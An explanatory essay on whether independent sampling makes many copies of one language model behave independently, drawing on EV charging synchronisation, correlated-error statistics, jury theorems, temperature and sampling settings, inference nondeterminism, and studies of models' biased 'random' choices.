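# Whether Sampling Randomness Makes Copies of a Language Model Behave Independently

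## Why device fleets act in step and language models might not

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random. Companies run many copies of the same model at once, and people now use them to make decisions as well as to write. If the random choices make the copies behave independently, a thousand copies facing the same decision will spread over the options, and their mistakes will partly cancel. Otherwise, the copies will behave more like a single copy. Electricity engineers have the same problem with much simpler machines, which make it easier to see what randomness does and where it has to act.

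### A peak at one in the morning

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 96 UK households that owned electric cars. Each home had a charger that could receive price signals and send back a record of the power it drew. The electricity supplier set the prices, which were typically lowest between 23:30 and 05:30, and a second company, the aggregator, scheduled each car's charging into the cheap hours. The charging was "uncoordinated" in the sense that neither the prices nor the schedules took account of how busy the local wires were.

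The 96 homes were not all on the same street, so the team fed their charging data into a simulation of two local networks, a semi-urban one with 120 homes and an urban one with 205. The researchers varied the share of homes with a car from 10% to 80%, the size of the network's transformer, and whether the car owners were placed near the transformer, far from it or at random. Homes without a car had the same background load in every run.

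At 10–20% ownership, charging spread through the cheap hours and did little harm. From about 20%, a distinct peak formed at around 01:00, when the tariff was lowest. It matched the ordinary evening peak somewhere between 20% and 30% ownership, and exceeded it beyond 30% in every network tested. Across all simulated ownership levels, the night peak reached at most 2.4 times the evening peak on the semi-urban network with the smallest transformer, and 4 times on the others. Moving the car owners around the network made almost no difference, so Samende and colleagues attribute the peak to timing rather than location.

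The trial used real charging data but simulated neighbourhoods, so the 30% threshold deserves some caution. Meter readings show a similar pattern, though. Rowland, in *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, examined half-hourly data from 854 homes for a week in November 2024, 408 of which had an electric car and a home charger. Demand jumped at 00:30, when one supplier's cheap rate began, and dropped at 05:30, when it ended. With cars in about half the homes, the night peak was twice the evening one. These homes came from the same volunteer panel as the trial's households, so this is not fully independent evidence. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, found in a field experiment that cheap off-peak prices moved charging out of the busy hours but also created new and larger "shadow peaks" of simultaneous charging.

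None of this requires the chargers to communicate. A scheduling rule takes a list of prices and returns a start time. If the rule is "start when the cheapest period begins", every charger with that rule and the same price list gets the same start time. Some cars are already full or away from home, which makes the fleet's behavior slightly less uniform. But people's irregular habits used to spread out the evening peak, and the software removes most of that variation.

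If a shared price makes the chargers act in step, removing it should spread them out. The project behind the trial tested this in June 2025, when some of the car owners let their schedulers run on a flat tariff, which charges the same price at every hour. According to Energy Systems Catapult's *Innovative demand management for Net Zero networks*, peak charging load fell by up to about 50%, and charging spread across the evening and night. A scheme to cap the group's total demand was running in the same weeks and may account for part of the fall, but this is still the most direct evidence here that the shared price synchronised the chargers.

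### Ten minutes of randomness

British regulations address part of this problem with a random delay. Since 30 June 2022, a new home or workplace charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The Department for Transport's *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021) justifies the delay by the risk to the grid when large numbers of chargers switch on or off at once, for instance when power returns after a cut. Smart meters already used a similar delay. The owner can override the wait, and chargers skip it when providing fast balancing services to the grid.

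Each charger makes its own draw, and the draw acts directly on the start time, the one quantity that must not coincide.

If 1,000 chargers of 7 kW each are scheduled for 00:30 and start without the delay, demand jumps by 7,000 kW at once. If the starts are spread evenly over ten minutes, between one and two chargers come on each second, and the load climbs by about 12 kW per second, reaching 3,500 kW at 00:35, when half the chargers are running. Random delays never spread the starts perfectly evenly, but with a thousand separate draws the variation is small. The number running at 00:35 would usually be within about 30 of 500, and on more than 99 nights in 100, fewer than ten chargers would start in any single second.

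Now suppose the manufacturer's server draws one random number each night and sends it to every charger. The start time, such as 00:33:12 or 00:38:40, is as unpredictable as before. But all 1,000 chargers start together and the jump is 7,000 kW again, so randomness that the whole fleet shares doesn't spread out the load.

Or suppose each charger draws its own random number, and the software uses it only to choose the wording of a message to the owner's phone. The messages would vary, but the chargers would all still start at the same time.

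A test of a single device can miss the first of these failures. TÜV SÜD's *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance with The Electric Vehicles* (2025), written for the UK's product safety regulator, proposed checking the delays with a runs test, which is a statistical test of whether a series of values looks random. Charger makers at the study's workshop agreed that the rule sets no particular standard of randomness and only requires that the delays are not predetermined. A charger that took its delay from the shared nightly number would pass a runs test, because its delays would vary at random from night to night. A tester would have to compare two chargers on the same night to find the problem.

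The randomness can also be turned off. Some makers told TÜV SÜD that their chargers had a setting to disable the delay permanently, which defeats its purpose. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposed letting owners skip the delay only for a single charging session. It would also extend the delay to heat pumps and home batteries, since these can act in step too.

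Even when it works, the delay has a limited effect because it shifts the start of each charge without changing its length. By 00:40 all 1,000 chargers are running and the load is 7,000 kW, where it stays until 03:30 if each car needs three hours. In half-hourly readings like Rowland's, the delay would lower the first half-hour's average from 7,000 kW to about 5,800 kW and leave the second unchanged. The load rises more gradually but still reaches the same level, so a night peak like the one in the trial would mostly remain.

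Ten minutes is too short a spread to lower the plateau much, because the starts would have to be spread over a time comparable to the length of a charge. If each charge took three hours and the starts were spread evenly over six, only about half the cars would be charging at once. The Department for Transport expected that the ten-minute default might have to increase as more people bought electric cars, and conceded that rules for individual devices could not fully protect the grid.

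### Where the randomness sits in a language model

A language model starts from a prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. From the weights and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The car should start charging at", it might give 40% to "midnight", 25% to "one", and the rest to other tokens.

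The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. An operator can adjust how random the draw is by setting the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often, while lowering it sharpens them. Close to zero, the most likely token is chosen almost every time, so a very low temperature is like a charger with its delay disabled.

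A copy, or instance, of a model is a separate run with the same weights as the other copies but no shared memory. Two people who ask the same model the same question at the same moment are using two copies.

The model's weights correspond to the charger's scheduling rule, and the prompt corresponds to the price signal. With only these two, copies given the same prompt should act in step, as the chargers did. But the copies also sample, which suggests the conjecture that separate random draws keep them from acting in step, as the random delay does for chargers.

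There are good reasons to think that sampling could keep copies of a language model from acting in step. Sampling is already part of how the text is generated, so no law is needed to add randomness. Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, each copy's draws are also independent of the others', unless an operator deliberately gives every copy the same random numbers. The copies are therefore like a fleet in which each device has its own random number, rather than one in which every device waits for the same number from the server.

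A charger also draws once per start, while a model draws at every token, which can be hundreds or thousands of times in one answer. If an answer had just 20 places with two equally likely continuations, and every other token were certain, there would be about a million equally likely answers, and two copies would match word for word about once in a million pairs. Each draw also changes the text from which the model computes its next probabilities, so small differences can grow. For example, a copy that happens to begin with the electricity bill may end up choosing a different hour from one that begins with battery health.

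A model's sampling can also spread start times over more than ten minutes. Suppose 1,000 copies each choose one of six cheap hours to start a three-hour charge, and the model gives every hour the same probability. About 167 cars would start in each hour, and sampling alone would cut the number charging at the busiest time from 1,000 to about 500. The British delay cannot produce a reduction that large.

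The result in that example depends on the equal probabilities. A regulator chose the width of the charger's delay and applied it to the start time, but no one makes the corresponding choice for a language model. How widely its answers spread over the six hours depends on the weights and the prompt, which the copies share. If the model puts 98% of its probability on 01:00, a thousand independent draws will send about 980 cars to that hour. And because sampling draws tokens, two copies can differ in nearly every sentence and still name the same hour, much like the chargers with their varied phone messages.

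So each copy does have its own randomness. Does that randomness affect the choice that should differ between copies, or mostly the words around it?

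## What it means for copies of one model to be independent

People who call copies of a model "independent" may mean that the copies' random draws are unrelated, that the copies usually act differently, or that they make mistakes on different cases, so that one tends to be right where another is wrong. Separate random draws guarantee only the first of these. Copies with unrelated draws can still act the same way in every case and therefore make the same mistakes.

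Suppose that 1,000 homes each have a copy of the same model, which decides when to charge the household's car. Every evening the electricity supplier sends all the homes the same notice, which describes the night's prices in ordinary prose. A copy makes an error if it misreads the notice and charges the car at an expensive time. Over many evenings the error rate is 10%, so an average of 100 cars a night charge at the wrong time. A grid operator could plan for 100 cars every night much more easily than for a number that is usually zero and occasionally 1,000, although the average is the same.

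### Unrelated draws

Because each copy makes its own draws, the probability of any pair of answers is a simple product once the weights and the notice are fixed:

P(copy 1 answers a and copy 2 answers b | weights, prompt) = P(a | weights, prompt) × P(b | weights, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given", and statisticians call this property conditional independence. It holds by construction, but it's weak. The equation still holds if the operator sets the temperature so low that every copy always gives the same answer, because that answer has probability 1 and 1 × 1 = 1.

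The words "given the prompt" matter because the copies' errors can be correlated for someone who doesn't know the prompt. Someone who hasn't read tonight's notice but learns that one copy misread it should suspect that the notice was confusing, and so should expect more errors than usual from the other 999 copies, even though the copies haven't influenced each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that human voters are independent just because they don't influence each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another, but shared evidence and shared ways of thinking still make the votes correlated. Copies of a model share both the notice and the weights used to interpret it.

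### How often two copies agree

Suppose the model can give n different answers, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ. Two copies both give answer 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, both give answer 2 with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on. The chance that they match is the sum of the squares:

agreement rate = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for two copies with the same input. If the model puts 95% on charging at 01:00 and 5% on waiting until tomorrow, the agreement rate is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. The draws are still independent, because finding out that the neighbour's copy chose 01:00 doesn't change the 95% chance that yours did.

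The agreement rate is lowest, at 1/n, when all n answers are equally likely. With six possible hours, two copies would still choose the same hour one time in six, since neither can see the other's choice. Ballestero and colleagues prove that in a game where two players win by choosing differently, a uniform random choice wins with probability (n − 1)/n whatever the other player does, and that no strategy guarantees more. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm with the same input always lose. Actual models fall between these two cases. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, pairs of copies told to choose differently matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people.

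An estimate of the agreement rate from repeated runs must not compare a run with itself. If 50 runs give 50 different answers, squaring each answer's share and adding the results gives 50 × (1/50)², or 2%, although no two runs agreed. Ballestero and colleagues therefore count only pairs of separate runs, which gives zero in this example.

If each of 1,000 copies independently chooses 01:00 with probability 0.95, the number choosing it has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 7. On nearly every night, the number will lie between 925 and 975. It is this steady because the copies choose independently, so their individual deviations cancel out and leave the shared preference.

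Drawing separate random numbers can even make matters worse. Suppose the local transformer can supply 500 cars at once. If all the homes used one random number from a central server, all 1,000 cars would charge at 01:00 on 95% of nights and none would on the other 5%. With separate draws, the transformer would be overloaded every night.

The problem here comes from the 95%, and giving every copy the same probabilities is fine in principle. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) analyse N agents that each decide whether to take one unit of a resource with capacity C. If each agent independently takes a unit with probability C/N, the expected demand equals the capacity. For 1,000 cars and room for 500, the probability would be one half and the standard deviation of demand about 16 cars. Demand would exceed 500 on slightly under half of all nights, but hardly ever by more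 than 50 cars. A lower probability would reduce overloads but leave more capacity unused.

### When the error rate varies from case to case

So far we have assumed that the model's probabilities are the same every night. In practice some notices are clearer than others, so the chance p that a copy misreads a particular night's notice varies from night to night. The average of p is p̄, which is 10% in the example, and K is the number of copies that err.

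On a night with a given p, the copies behave like N separate tosses of the same biased coin. K then has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Over many nights, the total variance is the average of the variance within nights plus the variance of the nightly means:

Var(K) = N·E[p(1 − p)] + N²·Var(p)

E is the average over nights. The N·E[p(1 − p)] term comes from sampling, and the N²·Var(p) term comes from differences between notices. The second term grows much faster as the fleet grows. As a share of the fleet, the scatter from sampling shrinks towards zero, while the swings between good and bad notices stay the same size.

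The same quantity, Var(p), determines the correlation between two copies. Give each copy a score of 1 if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. On a given night both copies err with probability p², so over all nights both err with probability E[p²]. Their covariance is E[p²] − p̄², which is Var(p). Each copy's score has variance p̄(1 − p̄), so the correlation is:

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Substituting ρ into the formula for Var(K) gives:

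Var(K) = N·p̄(1 − p̄)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Mori and Johnson derive this same expression for agents that draw on a shared resource.

A fleet of n fully independent copies would have an average error score with variance p̄(1 − p̄)/n. Setting that equal to the variance of the real fleet's average shows how many independent copies would be equally steady:

effective number of copies = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

All four fleets below have 1,000 copies and an average error rate of 10%. They differ only in how the errors are distributed over the nights.

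| Chance p that a copy errs | ρ | Agreement rate, averaged over nights | Standard deviation of the number of errors | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every night | 0 | 82% | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 7% on half the nights, 13% on the others | 0.01 | 82% | 31 | 91 |
| 55% on two nights in eleven, 0% on the others | 0.5 | 91% | 212 | 2 |
| 100% on one night in ten, 0% on the others | 1 | 100% | 300 | 1 |

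In the fleet with error rates of 7% and 13%, the difference between notices removes more than nine tenths of the fleet's effective size. Few people would spot so small a difference, and it doesn't change the agreement rate, rounded to a whole percentage. The agreement rate is a poor guide to correlation when errors are rare, because two copies that are each right 90% of the time will mostly agree even if their errors are independent.

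When ρ is above zero, the effective number of copies can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding more copies eventually helps very little. The limit is 2 when ρ = 0.5 and 100 when ρ = 0.01. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes such a limit for panels of models that judge other models' answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) expresses the same limit through the variance of the group's average, which approaches p̄(1 − p̄)ρ as the group grows.

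Researchers can estimate the effective number from data without knowing p for any single case. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses a method from survey statistics. Five models each judged a set of software packages, and the number of positive judgments per package had a variance of 1.17, about 3.1 times the roughly 0.38 expected from independent judgments. Dividing five by 3.1 gives roughly 1.6 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the mean correlation between its nine judges, which was 0.391 and gives 2.18 effective judges under the formula. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Both panels combined different models, so these figures don't measure copies of one model, but the same arithmetic applies to copies.

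The correlation also depends on which cases are tested. If a researcher runs 1,000 copies on a single notice, p can't vary, so ρ is zero however strangely the model interprets that notice. If the researcher tests the copies on a mixture of very easy and very confusing notices, ρ will be high. Conditional independence therefore allows the copies to be independent on every prompt but correlated over the month as a whole.

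### Why a varying p covers every case

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti largely justifies modeling the dependence between copies with one number p that varies from case to case, even though dependence can take many forms in general. The theorem applies to exchangeable events, whose joint probabilities stay the same when the events are reordered. Copies with the same weights and the same prompt fit that description, because renumbering the homes does not change those probabilities.

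De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) is a classic source for the idea, and Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, give a modern statement. For an unlimited exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no events, there is always some distribution μ of p such that:

P(k particular copies err and the other n − k don't) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

The events behave as if someone first drew p at random and every copy then tossed its own coin with probability p of heads. The theorem needs an unlimited sequence, and copies meet this condition in principle because the operator can always start one more. For most exchangeable events p is a mathematical abstraction, but for a language model it is the total probability that the model gives to all the wrong answers to tonight's notice.

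The correlation therefore can't be negative. Kerns and Székely show that the covariance under such a mixture equals a variance, which is never negative. Separate draws from a shared distribution can leave two copies uncorrelated, but they can't make a behavior less likely in one copy when the other shows it.

Two homes can't reliably avoid choosing the same time without some link between their choices. Suppose they each draw a slip from a hat that holds one marked 00:30 and one marked 03:30. Either home is equally likely to get either time, so the draws are exchangeable, but the homes never collide because taking one slip leaves only the other. No distribution of p can reproduce this. For a given p, both homes get 00:30 with probability p² and both get 03:30 with probability (1 − p)², and no value of p makes both probabilities zero.

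In a large fleet, any negative correlation between two homes must be tiny. Kerns and Székely's argument implies that it can't go below −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.001 for 1,000 homes. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) prove in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that any small group from a large exchangeable set looks almost like a mixture of independent draws. For two homes out of 1,000, the two distributions differ by at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 2. But tiny correlations between every pair add up. If a server assigned exactly 500 homes to each time, the standard deviation of the number at each time would fall from about 16 to zero, but comparing just two homes would show almost no sign of it.

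Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, even from models that aren't exchangeable, some hidden variable makes the models conditionally independent. An analyst who allows enough hidden structure can therefore explain away any amount of agreement, so this use of the representation calls for caution. Researchers who compare different companies' models disagree over how much hidden structure to allow.

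### Majority votes with correlated voters

People often run several copies of a model, hoping that a vote will correct individual mistakes. The theory goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who wrote about juries in 1785. If every voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each voter has a 10% error rate, the majority of three independent voters is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 is practically never wrong.

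Condorcet's argument requires that whether one voter is right be independent of whether another is, but it doesn't require voters to disagree. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that competent jurors' opinions should be correlated, because each juror is more likely to vote "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. Similarly, two copies that agree because both have read the notice correctly don't make a vote less reliable.

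When p varies across cases, the share of copies in a large group that err on each case is close to p for that case. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for models whose errors are independent once a shared hidden factor is known. A large vote therefore removes the randomness of sampling and leaves the model's most likely verdict, so the majority is wrong on almost every case where p is above one half and right on almost every case where p is below it.

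This can make a vote less accurate than a single copy. In one fleet in the table, each copy has a 55% chance of error on two nights in eleven. On those nights about 550 of the 1,000 copies are wrong, so the majority is wrong too. The vote therefore fails on 18% of nights, while a single copy fails on only 10%. In a second fleet, every copy errs on one night in nineteen, and each has a 5% chance of error on the other nights. This fleet has the same average error rate (10%), ρ (0.5) and effective number (2), but its majority is wrong on only about 5% of nights.

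So neither ρ nor the effective number determines how accurate a vote will be. They describe how steady the group's average is, but a vote's accuracy also depends on how often p crosses one half. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews research on correlated votes, notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

A standard model of dependence in this research has an opinion leader whom the other voters sometimes copy. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into covariances and correlations. In the simplest version, the leader is as accurate as everyone else and each voter follows the leader with probability q. Two voters then have a correlation of q², because they share the leader's error only if both follow. If q is 30%, ρ is 0.09, and 1,000 voters have an effective number of 11. Their majority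 is still practically never wrong, because each voter's error rate rises only to 37% when the leader is wrong.

At the other end of the range, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the correctness of trading signals from three different models. The models were about 60% accurate. If they had been independent, their majority vote would have been correct 64.9% of the time. It was correct 59.9% of the time, essentially no better than a single model, as expected from an effective number of 1.03.

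Jurors are in some ways like copies of a model given the same prompt, because they all see the same evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how this changes Condorcet's result. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. If ten jurors have voted wrongly, the eleventh probably will too, because they all saw the same misleading evidence. The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding more jurors can't raise it above that.

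Even a unanimous verdict has limited value in their model. If guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and the evidence points the wrong way one time in ten, a unanimous "guilty" from ten million jurors still leaves a 10% chance that the defendant is innocent.

Copies of a language model are in a worse position than these jurors. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, so a large jury at least arrives at the best interpretation of what it has seen. Nothing guarantees that copies meet this assumption. They share the notice and the weights used to interpret it, so a large vote among them arrives at the interpretation the model produces most often, which may be a poor one even when the notice is clear.

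Some theorems show that the majority of a large crowd can still find the truth when votes are correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes one that applies when the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This might happen in a human crowd if newcomers brought different information or had learned to think in different ways. For copies that receive the same prompt, the covariance between every pair is Var(p), so adding copies does not reduce the average.

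## How far sampling randomness reaches a decision

The software draws one token at a time, but the probability that a copy charges the car at 01:00 is a property of its whole answer. How widely the copies' charging times vary depends on what happens between a single draw and the final decision.

### From scores to a token

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The software divides each score zᵢ by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

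pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. At T = 1, the model's own probabilities are unchanged. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a single token determines when a car charges, and at temperature T = 1 the model gives 95% to 01:00 and 5% to 03:30, or odds of 19 to 1. At T = 2 the odds fall to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, so the split is about 81% to 19%. At T = 0.5 they rise to 19², or 361 to 1, so the split is about 99.7% to 0.3%. No finite temperature makes the split exactly even, because no root of 19 equals 1.

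Many operators also cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1 and draws one token using a pseudo-random number, which a program computes from a starting value called a seed.

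These cut-offs can remove an option. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only 01:00, so all 1,000 cars charge then. A min-p of 0.1 also removes 03:30, because 5% is less than a tenth of 95%, while a min-p of 0.05 keeps it. Such settings are common. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the recommended T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95. At that temperature, the probability of 03:30 falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the top-p cut-off removes it.

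An operator can't always change these settings. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 in its first reasoning models, released in 2024. Only some services offer top-k, which limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

### From a token to a choice

If the answer begins with "01:00", one draw determines the hour, and the hundreds of draws after it affect only the explanation. If the model writes reasoning first, the probability of 01:00 is a sum over all the reasoning texts that could lead to that answer.

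Suppose half the copies begin their reasoning with the electricity bill and half with battery health. Those that begin with the bill have a 99% probability of choosing 01:00, and those that begin with battery health have a 91% probability. Overall, 95% of the copies choose 01:00, so sampling has varied their reasoning but had little effect on their choice.

Now suppose that the bill always leads to 01:00 and the battery always leads to 03:30. The fleet splits evenly, even though no randomness is left when a copy outputs the hour, because an early token has already determined it. Gu and colleagues avoided measuring token probabilities after a reasoning text because the text might already have determined the answer.

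So sampling can change a decision. Hydari and Iqbal describe how a small difference between tokens can grow into a different action when a model works as an agent, a program that uses tools and takes several steps. Given the same customer complaint, the agent might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a person in a third. But this requires a step where the probabilities are fairly balanced between tokens that lead to different actions.

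### Why raising the temperature has limits

An operator who wants more spread could raise the temperature, but the setting applies to every token in the answer. Suppose that at a typical step one token makes sense and has 99.99% of the probability, while 100,000 stray tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally. Each stray token has a probability of one in a billion, but raising the temperature increases the probability of very unlikely tokens by the largest factor, and here there are 100,000 of them.

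| Temperature | Split of the 95/5 choice | Agreement rate | Chance of a stray token at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 99.4% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 95 / 5 | 90.5% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 88 / 12 | 78% | 9% |
| 2 | 81 / 19 | 70% | 76% |

At T = 1.5, about one token in eleven is nonsense, while the choice is still split 88/12. Real stray tokens don't share their probability equally, so the figures will differ, but the text can become unreadable well before the choice is balanced. A cut-off can keep the text readable at high temperatures by removing the stray tokens, but it can also remove the less likely option, depending on where the operator sets it and whether the software applies it before or after the temperature.

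### Different answers at temperature zero

At T = 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling one. Copies with the same prompt should then give identical answers, but they often don't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding. Every score depends on a very large number of additions, and because computers store only a limited number of digits, the order of those additions can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1.

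A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its programs may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The last digits of a score therefore depend on how busy the server is. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server produces the same results, but a user can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random.

*LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences build up through the model's layers and from one token to the next. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the text when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, because a change in the last digit can swap their order. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

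The effect can be large in long answers. Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from a Qwen3 model at T = 0 and got 80 different texts. When it switched to programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 were identical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which the batch size and the number and type of processors also affected the accuracy of reasoning models.

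This noise is still a poor way to make copies differ. In the 95/5 example, the two scores differ by ln 19, or about 2.9, which is far more than a change in the last digit. Every copy would choose 01:00 unless an earlier near-tie had led some of them to reason differently. The size of the noise also depends on other people's traffic, so nobody sets it. And most programs for the main calculation, matrix multiplication, treat every position in a batch alike, so copies whose requests land in the same batch could get the same rounding and the same answer.

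The provider can also remove the variation caused by rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes outputs repeatable but slows the model by 34% on average, compared with the 62% that Thinking Machines Lab reported for its own version. Rounding also shifts token probabilities at higher temperatures, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, but at those temperatures each copy already draws its tokens separately.

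The same LMSYS software lets users set a seed for each request, so that even an answer at T = 1 can be repeated exactly, which is useful for finding faults. But if an operator copied one seed into the settings of all 1,000 homes, every car would start charging at the same hour, like the chargers that shared one random number.

### Asking a model to choose at random

An operator might try to correct the model's lopsided probabilities by telling it to choose at random. The instruction is part of the prompt, so it could in principle change the probabilities to whatever the operator wants.

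In a security task, Gu and colleagues told Google's Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. They repeated the request in 1,024 separate calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C about 70% of the time, B about 30%, and A or D almost never. Two copies would therefore inspect the same server 58% of the time, compared with 25% if each server were equally likely. An attacker who noticed the pattern could succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choice were even.

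Sampling in these experiments follows the model's token probabilities faithfully, but the probabilities themselves are wrong. When the researchers asked OLMo 3 7B Think for a random digit, it gave 3 a probability of 69% and 7 a probability of 15%, which implies an agreement rate of 51%. In the base version, before post-training, every digit had between 5% and 14%, and the implied agreement rate was 11%, close to the minimum of 10%. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Llama model's token probabilities with its sampled answers and found that they matched closely.

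Small changes to the prompt can change which option a model favours. In Gu and colleagues' tests, models asked to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire" favoured "up", but they favoured "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" were listed first.

The results of a model's coin tosses depend on the language of the request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 random-choice tasks, with 50 separate draws per task at T = 1. GPT-5.1 split 54/46 in Chinese but 84/16 in English. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split 50/50 in Spanish but gave the same side all 50 times in Chinese, so a balanced result with one wording may not hold with another. Zheng and colleagues call the concentration on a few options "stochastic collapse" and found that it was worse in models that people rated as more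 capable.

Most models came much closer to random in the study's test of four-digit PINs. On its randomness index, which runs from 0 for a single repeated answer to 1 for an even spread, most models scored above 0.87 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.99. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below 0.27 and repeatedly gave the same PIN.

Applied to PINs, the published formula divides the spread of the answers by the largest spread possible over all 10,000 PINs. With only 50 draws, the result can't exceed about 0.42, even if every PIN is different, so the researchers must have used some other scale for this task. A high score presumably means that few of the 50 PINs were repeats. It doesn't show that a model uses all 10,000 evenly, because a model that chose evenly from just 1,000 PINs would produce only about one matching pair in 50 draws on average.

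Keeping copies apart only requires that they rarely choose the same PIN, though, and on this task copies of most of the models rarely did. One likely reason is that generating a PIN can take several random draws. If two copies matched on each digit 30% of the time, and the digits were independent, they would match on all four less than 1% of the time.

### Many numbers in one answer, or one number in many

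A model can also look random because it can see what it has already written. To separate this from independent choice, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions in two ways. In one test, a model listed 1,000 numbers in a single answer. In the other, it gave one number in each of 1,000 separate calls, without seeing its other answers.

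The models did poorly with lists and worse with separate calls. With lists, the best model, GPT-4o, passed a statistical test on 40% of the 15 distributions, and the median model passed on 7%, or one distribution. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none, and Llama 4 Scout passed on one.

A test with 1,000 answers can detect quite small deviations, so failing it doesn't by itself mean that copies would often match. But many of these deviations were large. One task was to give a 1 with probability 70% and a 0 otherwise. GPT-4o's list had almost exactly the right share of ones, but in separate calls GPT-4o and five other models were off by 31 or 32 percentage points, about the error from answering 1 every time. If a 1 meant charging a car at 01:00, roughly 1,000 cars would charge then instead of the intended 700.

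The difference arises because a model writing a list can correct itself, for example by making a zero more likely after several ones in a row, while a separate copy has no earlier answers to balance. Gu and colleagues saw the same effect when they put all the previous answers into the prompt. The numbers became fairly evenly distributed, but each tended to differ from the ones just before it. They also found lists that repeated every ten numbers. When they requested many lists, the first numbers were still biased, so a copy would gain nothing by writing a list and using its first entry.

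A list can still help if one copy writes it and a separate program gives each home one entry. This is central coordination, so the homes are no longer choosing independently.

Zhao and colleagues also tested random choices that were part of a writing task. They asked for 1,000 medical exam questions in separate calls, with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 55% of the questions and at A in less than 5%. In another test, they asked models to describe a person in a coat, with the coat's color spread evenly over seven options. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

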